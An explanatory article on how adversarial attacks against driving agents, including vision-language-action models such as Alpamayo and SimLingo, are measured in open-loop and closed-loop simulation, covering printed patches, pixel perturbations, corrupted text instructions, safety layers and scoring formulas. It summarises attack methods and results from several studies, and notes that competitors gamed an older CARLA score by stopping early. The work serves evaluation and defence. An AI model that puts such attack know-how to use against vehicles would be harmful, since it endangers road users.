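# Measuring attacks on driving agents in closed-loop simulation with safety layers

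## Driving agents, their safety layers and the attacks on them

A driving agent is a computer program that drives a vehicle. It takes in camera images, and often map data, satellite positioning, laser range measurements (lidar) or written instructions, and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. Most current agents are built around a learned model, usually a neural network trained on examples of human or simulated driving. A small, deliberately chosen change to such a network's input can cause a large error in its output. Researchers call an input changed in this way an adversarial example.

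The learned model, however, is only one part of the agent. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that controllers and fixed rules sit between the model and the wheels, so an attack that misleads the model may not change how the car drives. Measuring an attack therefore requires choosing where in that chain to measure its effect.

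### From camera image to wheels

For example, a car may be travelling along a straight street at 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h). The model turns an image from the front camera into a short list of waypoints, which are positions the car should reach at fixed times in the near future. The waypoints encode both speed and direction. If they are half a second and 4 metres apart, the car should keep going at 8 m/s. If they are closer together on the road, it should slow down, and if they bend left, it should steer left.

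A controller converts the waypoints into commands. Research agents mostly use a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which compares the desired heading and speed with the actual ones. It computes a correction from the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. It then outputs three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake.

Some models predict the three control values directly instead of waypoints. Wong and colleagues catalogued nine open-source agents from a public competition held in CARLA, a driving simulator. Five predict only waypoints, three predict only controls, and one, TCP, predicts both. Waypoints have a practical safety advantage because software can check a planned path against the road edge or the positions of other cars before the vehicle follows it. A steering value alone gives the software much less to check.

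The agent may then apply rules to the model's output. TCP and NEAT, another of the nine, compare the model's waypoints with the next satellite-positioning target on the route. If the directions differ too much, the agent ignores the waypoints and steers towards the target. The vehicle then moves within the limits of its mass, tyres and brakes, the camera takes a new image from a slightly different place, and the cycle starts again.

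### The learned model

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call a system end-to-end when training optimises everything from sensor data to driving action or planned route for the driving task itself. Traditional systems had separate modules for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning, and engineers tuned each for its own goal. End-to-end models can still have internal structure, and many build a top-down map of the scene before planning.

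A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It can describe a junction or recommend slowing down, but another component has to turn the recommendation into a braking force. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), these models reason well about unusual scenes but are too slow for real-time control, so the robotaxi company uses them to give hints to a faster system.

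A vision-language-action model closes that gap by adding a component that produces waypoints or controls. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single systems, in which one network maps images and instructions to actions, from dual systems, in which a slow language model provides guidance to a separate planner. SimLingo, which drives in CARLA, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo, which outputs written reasoning along with its planned path, are two vision-language-action models that appear often in attack research.

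### Safety layers

A safety layer is any component outside the learned model that can block or replace the model's commands to prevent harm. A safety layer that works by explicit rules, such as a minimum following distance, is a shield. Each time a safety layer changes or overrides a command counts as an intervention. The route rule in TCP and NEAT is a borderline case because it is meant to correct navigation errors but can act as a shield under attack.

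In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated several safety layers around openpilot, a driver-assistance program that people use in real cars. Emergency braking acts when the time to collision (the distance to the object ahead divided by the closing speed) falls too low. A command check passes only accelerations between −3.5 and 2 m/s². A simulated human driver reacts after 2.5 seconds. When these conflict, emergency braking has the highest priority and the command check the lowest. The command check would pass gentle acceleration towards a stationary lorry, since this is well inside the permitted range.

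Companies describe similar arrangements in their products. Waymo has a separate onboard system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes Alpamayo as paired with "independent safety checks". A check can be independent in the sense that it runs as separate software but still rely on the same camera data as the driving model, in which case one attack can mislead both. Protection against such an attack depends on independent input, meaning sensor data that the attack does not affect. Chen and colleagues tested emergency braking with and without such input. Neither company's description makes clear which data its checks use.

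Many research models have no safety layer. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacks four planners that score a fixed set of candidate paths and return the highest-scoring one, with no geometric or physical check afterwards. A high attack score against such a planner is evidence about the planner, but it doesn't show what would happen in a car with working emergency brakes.

### What the attacks alter

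In a printed-patch attack, the attacker puts a pattern on a surface that will come into the camera's view, such as a billboard, the road or the back of another vehicle, without touching the car. The patch has to work while its size and angle in the image keep changing. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, simulated patches on a roadside billboard and on the advertising panel of a bus shelter. The bus-shelter patch came into view at about 30 metres and filled only 5–7% of the image width when the car was 10 metres from the crossing.

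An image perturbation alters the pixels of a camera image after the camera takes it. Bouzidi and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by at most 8 steps out of 255, which is hard to see. The attacker must be able to intercept the camera feed before it reaches the model, which is a far stronger assumption than access to a billboard.

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted the text that Alpamayo receives without altering the images. They changed capital letters, scrambled words and added stray characters while preserving the meaning. Faulty speech recognition could garble an instruction in much the same way without an attacker, so their experiments are also relevant to ordinary reliability.

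Attacks can also be simulated by falsifying values after the perception model has produced them. Chen and colleagues overwrote outputs of openpilot's perception model, such as the distance to the car ahead or the curvature of the desired path, with errors of the size that patches had caused in earlier studies. They did this instead of showing openpilot a patch because only some patches cause a wrong prediction that then leads to unsafe driving. The method is well suited to testing safety layers, but its crash rates measure what happens once the model is wrong, not how often a real patch would make it wrong.

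*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adds two types of attack to the four above: tampering with a robot's readings of its own state, and attacks on training data. Attacks on training data plant a fault before the model is in use, whereas the other four all act while the vehicle is driving.

### What the attacker knows

Security researchers state their assumptions about the attacker in a threat model. A white-box attacker knows the attacked model's internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Bouzidi and colleagues assumed white-box access in their main tests to find out what the strongest attacker could do. Fernandez and colleagues assumed black-box access, as did Teymoorianfard and colleagues, who also barred the attacker from inserting new instructions.

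These labels usually cover only the learned model. In Wong and colleagues' study, the attacker knows the image model's parameters but not the controller or the rules. The attacker also cannot alter the lidar or satellite-positioning data, or change the patch once it is in place. When a rule defeats such a patch, the result applies only to attackers who do not know about the rule. An attacker who had read the agent's code might do better, and Wong and colleagues propose that threat models also cover that knowledge.

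### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded inputs that its output can't affect. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the vehicle and so determines the next input. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes closed-loop driving as "a time-coupled system" for this reason. According to *DrivingBench* (2026), driving tests of language models have mostly been open-loop questions about recorded scenes or closed-loop runs in simulation. Its own test lets general-purpose AI agents steer a real car.

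Suppose, for example, that a car approaches a stop sign at 10 m/s and the sign is visible from 60 metres away. A human driver holds that speed until 20 metres before the line, then brakes at a steady 2.5 m/s² and stops at the line. The approach takes eight seconds, so a camera recording ten frames a second captures 80 frames.

Two hypothetical attacks target a simple agent that brakes at the same 20-metre mark if its model detects the sign in the current frame. Attack A hides the sign while the car is 60 to 25 metres away, and attack B hides it from 20 to 4 metres. On the recording, A succeeds in 35 of the 80 frames (44%) and B in about 22 (28%), so A looks stronger.

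With the agent in control, the order reverses. Under A, the agent detects the sign again at 25 metres, brakes on time and stops at the line. Under B, it does not brake at 20 metres and detects the sign again only at 4 metres, still travelling at 10 m/s. Stopping would then require braking at 12.5 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver, so the car runs the sign. The recording could not show this because the human driver was already braking in every frame below 20 metres. An agent that tracked objects from one frame to the next might retain the earlier detection of the sign and stop even under B.

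An attack's effect also depends on distance and vehicle dynamics. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that designers of earlier stop-sign attacks had used unrealistic apparent sizes for the sign and had not accounted for how the vehicle and the rest of the driving system behave. According to earlier work described in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), an attack can make a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time without affecting the complete system.

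### Four points of measurement

An attack success rate is the share of trials that meet the attacker's stated condition, which can refer to any of four points in the chain.

| Point | What the tester records | At the stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | Waypoints, controls or text | Waypoints continue past the line |
| Command after the safety layer | Steering, throttle and brake values sent to the vehicle | A map-based rule brakes, or nothing does |
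| Vehicle's motion | Position, speed, deceleration | The car stops, or crosses the line at speed |
| Outcome on the road | Collisions, rule violations, unfinished routes | A traffic violation, perhaps a crash |

At each point the tester needs to compare the attacked run with a benign run, which is the same scenario without the attack, because agents also make mistakes when they aren't attacked. Teymoorianfard and colleagues, for instance, count a changed path as a successful attack only if its error is larger than the error in the benign run. The last row includes residual harm, which is the collisions, violations and other damage that still occur under attack with the safety layer working.

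Surveys usually divide the chain more coarsely. *SoK* (2022), a review of security research on autonomous driving, separates component-level evaluation of the attacked model alone from system-level evaluation of driving behaviour with the full software and closed-loop control. Only 16 of the 63 works it covered did any system-level evaluation. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) likewise counts a system-level attack as successful only if the model's error spreads and makes the vehicle violate its requirements. Splitting the later part of the chain into command, motion and outcome shows where an attack stopped.

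A metric's name does not always indicate the stage at which it was measured. Fernandez and colleagues used a driving simulator, but their attack success rate measures the model's output, as the share of frames in which the model recommends the unsafe action. Even a "collision rate" can come from an open-loop test. Teymoorianfard and colleagues computed one by comparing predicted paths with the recorded positions of other road users, and reported closed-loop collisions separately.

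Wong and colleagues traced one patch attack from the model's output to the car's movement. On a straight road, the patch made TCP's model aim left, towards the oncoming lane, but TCP did not issue a left steering command and the car stayed in its lane. When they switched off TCP's rules, the attack caused a lane violation.

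## Open-loop attack scores and what they predict

A researcher needs a simulator and a complete agent to follow an attack through to the car's movement, as Wong and colleagues did with TCP. An open-loop test needs only the model and some recordings, and for years it was the normal way to evaluate an attack. In the *SoK* survey, 74.6% of works tested only the attacked component. Only 7.4% of works on camera-based object detection, the most studied target, included any test of the full system, although almost all attack research on drones and speech recognition did. The survey drew mainly on papers from 2017 to 2021, so these figures describe the field's early years.

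### Displacement error, accuracy and success rates

Displacement error is the distance between where the model plans to be and where the recorded driver actually went. If the model plans positions p₁ to p_T and the driver's recorded positions are r₁ to r_T, the average displacement error is

ADE = (1/T) · Σ |p_t − r_t|

and the final displacement error is the last distance alone, |p_T − r_T|. Many papers call both of them L2 error.

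The formula does not account for the direction of an error. A plan that runs one metre behind the recorded driver in the same lane has the same one-metre error as a plan that runs one metre to the left, over the centre line. A safe alternative, such as passing a parked van a little later than the driver did, also counts as error.

On easy recordings, open-loop error may hardly depend on the camera. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a small network given only the car's speed and acceleration matched the best models on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings. About three quarters of nuScenes is simple straight driving, according to *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025). No camera attack could affect such a network, so it would look both accurate and perfectly robust. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues,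 2025) tested a network of this kind on harder recordings, of traffic filmed at 15 Beijing intersections and rebuilt in CARLA. Its average error was 8.36 metres, against 0.89 to 1.08 metres for three models that use cameras.

For models that answer in text, testers often report accuracy, the share of questions about a recorded scene that the model answers correctly. Accuracy usually gives a question about the colour of a traffic light the same weight as one about a parked van. It also doesn't measure how the agent uses the answers, and a wrong answer doesn't affect the driving if the planner never reads the text.

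An attack success rate depends on the attacker's condition and on how many tries count. A tester may call an attack successful if any of N tries works. If each try works independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so an attack that works 5% of the time reaches about 40% with ten tries. By the same arithmetic, a model that makes the error by chance in 5% of benign samples will make it at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time, so the comparison is fair only if the benign run also gets ten tries. Whether ten tries are realistic depends on the situation. For example, a car passes a given billboard once, but its camera may take 80 images on the way.

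### The PDM score

NAVSIM is a benchmark built from recordings of real driving in the United States and Singapore. The model receives the sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds. Software then simulates a car following that plan, in ten steps a second, while all other road users move exactly as they did in the recording. Guo and colleagues give the formula for the resulting PDM score:

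PDM = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits another road user.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the whole car stays on the drivable surface and 0 if any corner leaves it.
- TTC is 0 if the time to collision drops below one second at any moment, and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a fraction of what a rule-based reference planner could safely cover.
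- C (comfort) is 0 if the car exceeds any of several limits, such as braking harder than 4.05 m/s², and 1 otherwise.

Suppose a benign plan is safe and smooth and covers 80% of the reference distance. Its score is (5 + 4 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If an attack makes the model brake hard to a halt on an empty road, the plan loses its comfort points and nearly all its progress points, and the score falls by more than half, to about 5/12, or 0.42. If the attack instead makes the car clip another car at walking pace, the score is 0, the same as for a head-on crash at speed, because the formula doesn't include impact speed. A fall in the average score can therefore mean many needless stops or a smaller number of collisions, and the separate terms are needed to tell which.

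This simulation is an open-loop test because the model plans only once and never receives an image from the simulated car. Bouzidi and colleagues describe it as closed-loop, since a controller steers the car along the plan.

### *Off the Rails*, a worked case

Bouzidi and colleagues attacked four NAVSIM planners by changing pixels in the front camera image. They designed the changes to push each planner towards paths that speed ahead, leave the road or brake abruptly, all of which lower the PDM score. Each arrow in the table runs from the benign result to the attacked one.

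| Planner | PDM score | Fall in score | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.91 → 0.37 | 60.0% | 1.0% → 38.4% | 2.0% → 32.0% |
| GTRS-DP | 0.78 → 0.16 | 80.1% | 11.3% → 50.7% | 3.5% → 60.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 0.83 → 0.22 | 72.9% | 9.5% → 45.0% | 0.4% → 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.83 → 0.50 | 39.8% | 7.9% → 25.8% | 1.0% → 10.5% |

The attack success rate was 100% for all four planners. Three of them collided in 8 to 11% of benign runs, so the attack added 18 to 39 percentage points to the collision rate. The paper's conclusion gives 60.4% as the highest collision rate, but in its results table that figure is GTRS-DP's off-road rate.

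The 100% success rate is much less informative than the collision rates. Bouzidi and colleagues count an attack as successful if it lowers the PDM score by any amount. They also seem to count success per driving log rather than per scene, since in a test on one log the success rate is always 0 or 100%, while the collision rates move in steps of one twelfth. If so, a 100% success rate means only that the average score fell in every log.

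A control experiment shows how easily a patch can count as successful. It compared designed patches with a patch of random colours, both pasted onto images of nearby vehicles. The random patch "succeeded" in 42 to 55% of cases, although it changed the average scores by no more than 0.5%. That is roughly what one would expect if scores shift slightly up or down and every drop counts as a success. On GTRS-Aug, the designed patch succeeded in 50.8% of cases and the random patch in 47.8%, which looks like no effect. Yet the designed patch raised the collision rate from 2.6% to 9.1%, while the random patch left it at 2.6%.

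The success rate is just as unhelpful at the top of its range. In a separate test, the researchers smoothed the attacked images before DiffusionDrive received them. Collisions under attack fell from 44.3% to 27.2%, but the success rate stayed at 100%. Anyone who read only the success rate would conclude that smoothing did nothing. (For the three GTRS planners it really did do almost nothing.)

Collision rates under attack should be compared with the benign rate from the same test. GTRS-Dense collided in 7.9% of benign runs in the pixel test but in only 0.7% in the patch test, which kept only scenes with a suitable vehicle nearby. A 3% collision rate under attack would be below the benign rate in the pixel test but about four times the benign rate in the patch test.

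Tests on recordings ignore the time an attack takes to compute. The researchers computed new pixel changes for every image, which took one to two seconds each time. A car at 10 m/s would travel 10 to 20 metres in that time, and its camera would be capturing different images. The researchers therefore also tried one fixed pattern for all images, which is closer to what an attacker could use on a moving car. Collision rates under this attack ranged from 15.2 to 44.7%. For GTRS-Dense, the fixed pattern raised the collision rate by only about four points from the 11.1% measured without an attack in the same test.

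### From a planned collision to a crash

A NAVSIM collision rate is the share of four-second plans that would hit something if the car followed them to the end. A real agent follows only the start of each plan, because it makes a new one several times a second.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and a stationary lorry is 30 metres ahead. Under attack, the model plans to hold this speed, which would bring the car to the lorry after three seconds, so NAVSIM records a collision. In a closed-loop drive, the model would plan again from closer images. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 12.5 metres, so the car can begin to brake as late as 1.75 seconds into the original plan. If the attack stops working before then, the car stops in time. If it doesn't, emergency braking with independent input might still prevent the crash. An attack that works only on scattered images can therefore have a high open-loop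 collision rate but cause few crashes.

Open-loop tests can also understate harm. If an attack makes every plan drift 30 centimetres left over four seconds, each plan still hits nothing and stays on the road, so its PDM score barely changes. But if the drift continues uncorrected, a car 1.8 metres wide that starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane crosses the line after about 11 seconds. Wang and colleagues call this build-up of small errors the snowball effect. Their example is a planner that drives slightly too slowly, misses a green light, waits through the red and eventually runs out of time on the route.

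Replayed traffic also distorts the count. It adds collisions because a driver who would have braked for the attacked car can't react in a recording. But Wang and colleagues point out that cutting in just ahead of another car may look safe in NAVSIM because that car carries on as recorded. In reactive traffic, the other driver might brake or swerve and create a new hazard.

### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

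Open-loop scores could still be useful stand-ins if models that scored well on recordings also drove well. Wang and colleagues tested this with published results for models that other researchers had evaluated both on recordings and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two scores:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

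Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, −1 means they have the reverse order, and values near 0 mean they have no relation.

The paper reports a correlation of ρ = −0.36 across seven models between displacement error and driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions. Lower error should go with better driving, so a good predictor would have a ρ close to −1. The reported correlation is negative, as expected, but weak. If error and score were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance 43% of the time. Recalculating ρ from the paper's own table gives about −0.14, which is even weaker.

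The PDM score did far better, with ρ = 0.90 across eight models and a 0.2% probability of so strong a result by chance. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 0.5 to 0.98 by the usual approximation. Driving scores from repeated CARLA runs of one model can also differ by around 5 points, which is more than the gap between some neighbours in the ranking. The correlations of −0.36 and 0.90 are not directly comparable, because they come from partly different models and from two versions of the driving score, only one of which penalises driving too slowly.

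The PDM score's collision term predicted driving score less well than its progress term did, with a correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.83. One reason is that all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collisions, so the term barely separates them. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow, cautious driving. That explanation is doubtful, because by their own account the version of the driving score used in this comparison leaves those penalties out.

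Guo and colleagues compared 20 training checkpoints of a single model, iPad, so differences in model design played little part. A PDM-type total score and its progress term correlated positively with closed-loop driving. The collision and time-to-collision terms correlated negatively, so checkpoints with safer plans on recordings tended to drive worse. The researchers suspect this is because replayed traffic doesn't react to the driving agent, while other cars in Bench2Drive do. Comfort also correlated negatively, probably because many Bench2Drive routes contain a hazard that requires hard braking.

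Yu and colleagues reported both displacement error and driving score for five models. The rank correlation of their published results is about −0.70, much stronger than −0.36, but most of it comes from two weak models that did badly on both measures. Among the other three, VAD had the lowest error (0.89 metres) and a driving score of 62.3, while UniAD had the highest error (1.08 metres) and a driving score of 77.6. As UniAD trained, its open-loop collision rate tracked its closed-loop results, though with large fluctuations. The opposite happened with iPad. The traffic may explain the difference, because other road users in DriveE2E replay their recorded movements even in the closed-loop test.

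On this evidence, the PDM score is a reasonable way to rank ordinary driving models, and displacement error is a poor one unless the differences are large. But all of these studies compare unattacked models, and none measured whether an attack that lowers a model's open-loop score makes it drive worse by a corresponding amount.

Two differences give good reason to doubt that the correlations hold for attacked planners. The eight models in the PDM comparison scored between 83 and 94 out of 100. On the same scale, the attacked planners in *Off the Rails* scored between 16 and 50, a range with no closed-loop driving data. An ordinary model's mistakes arise from its training, whereas Bouzidi and colleagues selected errors for their effect on the behaviours that the PDM score measures. The score may therefore be a poor guide to those errors even if it summarises ordinary mistakes fairly.

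A direct test would run the same attacks on recordings and in closed loop and compare the effects. *SoK* includes a small experiment of this kind, with simulated stop-sign attacks under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector alone and for the whole driving system differed considerably and often contradicted each other. This is at least evidence about attacks, but it may not apply to end-to-end agents, because the attacks targeted an object detector in a traditional modular system.

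### What open-loop tests are good for

The obvious argument for open-loop attack scores is that they take less time to produce. In Yu and colleagues' closed-loop test, UniAD needed 103 seconds per scene. One pass through 200 scenes would therefore take nearly six hours, and an attack study needs a benign pass and an attacked pass for every attack, preferably repeated several times. According to Wang and colleagues, open-loop tests of a model are orders of magnitude faster and almost perfectly repeatable, so small effects aren't lost in the noise between runs. Searching for an attack takes more compute, but Bouzidi and colleagues still needed only a single graphics card.

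Recordings also isolate the model's own weaknesses from the behavior of the rest of the car, which helps developers see where the model needs work. In a closed-loop test, two cars under different attacks soon end up in different places with different camera images, so it is hard to tell which attack was stronger. On recordings, every attack starts from the same images. Bouzidi and colleagues could therefore compare their attack with an older one under the same limit on pixel changes. The older attack, which aimed to increase the model's training error, lowered PDM scores by 16 to 45%, while theirs, which aimed to produce unsafe paths, lowered them by 40 to 80%. They also showed that attacks on the front camera did more damage than attacks on either side camera.

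An open-loop test can rule out some closed-loop effects if it uses a recording of the agent's own benign run. Suppose the tester adds the attack to every image in that recording and the model's output never changes. The first command is then the same as in the benign run, so in a deterministic simulator the car moves to the same place, where the next command is also the same, and so on to the end of the route. The attacked drive would be identical to the benign one. If even one output changes, this argument fails and the tester has to run the attack in closed loop.

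## Closed-loop simulation and the scores it produces

A closed-loop test needs a simulator that can generate the camera views from wherever the agent drives the car. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) calls CARLA the most widely used platform for such tests. Many researchers use the scoring rules of CARLA's public competition, the Leaderboard, even when they don't enter it.

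### One step in CARLA

CARLA usually advances in fixed steps of 0.05 seconds. Each step goes roughly as follows:

1. CARLA renders the camera images and computes the other sensor readings for the car's present position.
2. The agent runs its model, its controller and any rules, and returns values for steering, throttle and brake.
3. The traffic manager, which drives the other cars, reads the position and speed of every vehicle and pedestrian. It then sends commands to all its cars in one batch, as CARLA's *Traffic Manager* documentation explains.
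4. The physics engine moves everything forward by 0.05 seconds.
5. The scoring software checks whether the car has hit something or broken a traffic rule, and logs any infraction.

A printed patch is part of the simulated scene, so it is present before step 1, and CARLA draws it at the right size and angle as the car approaches. The attacker adds an image perturbation between steps 1 and 2.

In synchronous mode, CARLA waits for the agent's command before it computes the next step. Without this, according to CARLA's documentation, camera images usually arrive a couple of frames late, which at 10 m/s means about a metre of travel. But no simulated time passes during the wait, so slow components aren't penalised. The car would not move during the seconds that the attack in *Off the Rails* needs for each image. A slow driving model or safety layer gets the same advantage. The tester can account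 for computing time by delaying each command by a fixed number of steps, for example four steps of 0.05 seconds for a component that needs 0.2 seconds.

### Simulators that render and simulators that react

Simulators differ in whether they produce camera images and whether other traffic responds to the car. nuPlan tests only the planner, giving it the positions of other road users. It renders no camera images, so researchers cannot test a patch in it. Its traffic either replays a recording or reacts through a simple car-following rule. MetaDrive generates its own road layouts and can render plain camera images. Its traffic can also replay a recording or react. NVIDIA's AlpaSim builds its images from reconstructions of real drives, so they look much more like real camera input. Its traffic is configurable, so a study that uses it needs to state whether the other cars reacted.

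Even in a reactive simulator, the score may not describe what the car did. HUGSIM, which also reconstructs recorded scenes, lets the car leave the recorded path, but according to Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, its score rates the path the model planned instead of the path the car drove.

### The driving score

CARLA's driving score for one route is

driving score = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route that the agent completed and P is the infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. In the first version of the rules, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, every infraction multiplies P by a fixed factor: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign.

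Suppose an agent completes its route but hits one car. Its score is 100 × 0.6 = 60. A second agent drives without any infraction but stops permanently at 60% of the route, perhaps because a safety layer never releases the brake. Its score is 60 × 1 = 60. If both agents scored 100 in their benign runs, an attack has lowered each score by 40 points, even though only the first agent crashed.

The factors also weigh some infractions oddly against each other. On a full route, running two red lights gives a score of 49, slightly worse than the 50 for hitting one pedestrian. Like the PDM score, the driving score ignores the speed of an impact.

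CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* kept these factors and added penalties for driving much more slowly than nearby traffic, for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle and for getting stuck in a scenario. The current version, 2.1, has a different formula. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty is

P = 1 / (1 + Σ c_j · n_j)

where n_j is the number of infractions of type j and c_j is a coefficient: 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.6 for a static object, 0.4 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. For a single infraction the change is small, but for several it is large.

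| Infractions on a completed route | Score, versions 1.0 and 2.0 | Score, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian collision | 50 | 50 |
| One vehicle collision | 60 | 58.8 |
| One static-object collision | 65 | 62.5 |
| One red light | 70 | 71.4 |
| One stop sign | 80 | 80 |
| Five vehicle collisions | 7.8 | 22.2 |

CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 because competitors had found that they could score more by stopping early. Under the old formula, an agent that hit one vehicle in every tenth of a route would score 100 × 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6, if it finished, but 20 × 0.6², or 7.2, if it stopped after a fifth. An attack that froze the agent at that point would raise its score twelvefold. Under the new formula, the same agent gets 8.3 for a fifth of the route and 12.5 for all of it, so it scores more by finishing. The fix works when infractions are spread evenly along the route. But if the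 only danger comes in the last tenth, an agent that stops before it still gets 90, while one that finishes and hits a vehicle gets 58.8.

CARLA advises against comparing scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1, so it matters which version a study used. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used version 1.0 for its attacks on two agents. Bench2Drive multiplies penalties as version 2.0 does, but one of its two scoring protocols leaves out the slow-driving penalty, moves speed into a separate efficiency score and relaxes the time limit. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 with the penalty and 73.86 under the more lenient protocol. A safety layer that only slowed the car down could lose points under the protocol with the penalty but not under the lenient one. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues used a driving score without the speed term.

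The 2.1 formula appears in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* by Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), who tested on 20 long routes totalling about 250 km. Their best agent scored 5.1 on those routes and 87.0 on Bench2Drive, where routes are about 150 metres long. Under attack, a score of 5.1 can fall by at most 5.1 points, so a drop in points is hard to interpret without the benign score and the length of the routes.

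The average driving score over many routes can't be split into its parts either. Koran and colleagues' best agent completed 41.9% of the distance on average, with an average penalty of 0.217. Multiplying these gives 9.1, not the reported 5.1, because CARLA multiplies the two figures for each route before averaging. A reader needs the figures for each route to tell whether an attack caused stops or crashes.

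An agent can also earn a middling score without perception. On a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran a program that ignored its sensors, held a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the next point on the route. It scored 48.6. The camera-based models UniAD and VAD scored 53.4 and 52.4 with Bench2Drive's default controller, which sometimes replaces the model's steering. An attack that completely blinded UniAD might therefore lower its score by only about five points, provided the car kept following the route.

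### Success rate

Bench2Drive's success rate is the share of routes that the agent completes without any infraction. It gives no partial credit, so it can distinguish between models with similar driving scores. In results that Wang and colleagues collected, VAD and ThinkTwice had driving scores of 39.4 and 39.9, but VAD succeeded on 10% of routes and ThinkTwice on 28%.

For attack research, success rate has the same weakness as driving score. If an attack lowers it from 70% to 50%, the agent may have crashed on the additional failed routes, or it may have waited at a green light until time ran out. Once a route has failed, later events don't change its result, so an attack that turns a scraped kerb into a pedestrian collision doesn't change the success rate.

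### What CARLA logs

CARLA writes a log for each route with separate lists for collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and static objects, red lights, stop signs, driving outside the route's lanes and, in newer versions, driving too slowly. It also logs why a run ended early, which happens if the car strays more than 30 metres from the route, does nothing for 180 simulated seconds or takes too long. For attack studies, these lists are more useful than the score. Readers can also use them to recompute the score, which is sensible because the sample log in CARLA's documentation shows a penalty of 0.8 for a run with one red light, where the formulas give 0.70 or 0.71.

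The entries aren't independent. Koran and colleagues found that many timeouts and blocked cars resulted directly from an earlier collision, so one crash may appear under two or three headings.

Lane departures lower the CARLA score very little because they have no fixed penalty, and the car only loses credit for the distance it drove outside its lanes. If an attack pushes the car into the oncoming lane for 20 metres of a 1,130-metre route, and there is no oncoming traffic, the score falls by less than two points, compared with 20 points for a missed stop sign.

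CARLA's standard log doesn't record near misses. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and its emergency brake acts 6.5 metres from a stationary lorry. Braking at 8 m/s², the car stops in 6.25 metres, with 25 centimetres to spare. The log would be the same if the agent had slowed gently from 40 metres away. It has no field for the smallest time to collision, the closest distance to a pedestrian, hard braking or an intervention by a safety layer. The tester has to record the positions and speeds of all nearby road users at every step and calculate these values afterwards. The omission matters most in tests of safety layers, because a layer that works turns crashes into near misses.

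### *AD2*: the same score for opposite failures

Sahu and colleagues attacked two agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a single 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. Both agents combine cameras with lidar, but the attacks altered only the camera images. The first attack blurred the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The second added faint traces of objects that weren't there, changing each colour value by at most 4 or 8 steps. The third added coloured strips like those electromagnetic interference can produce, at three levels of severity. The table gives the results when the attack altered every image.

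| Attack | Transfuser: route completed | Transfuser: penalty P | Transfuser: score | Interfuser: route completed | Interfuser: penalty P | Interfuser: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.0 | 100 | 74.2% | 1.0 | 74.2 |
| Blur | 64.8% | 0.002 | 0.13 | 9.2% | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| Ghost objects, limit 4 | 100% | 0.23 | 23.4 | 100% | 0.7 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, limit 8 | 100% | 0.05 | 5.4 | 100% | 0.5 | 50 |
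| Strips, low | 100% | 0.13 | 13.0 | 100% | 0.7 | 70 |
| Strips, medium | 69.9% | 1.0 | 69.9 | 100% | 1.0 | 100 |
| Strips, high | 0.26% | 1.0 | 0.26 | 100% | 0.6 | 60 |

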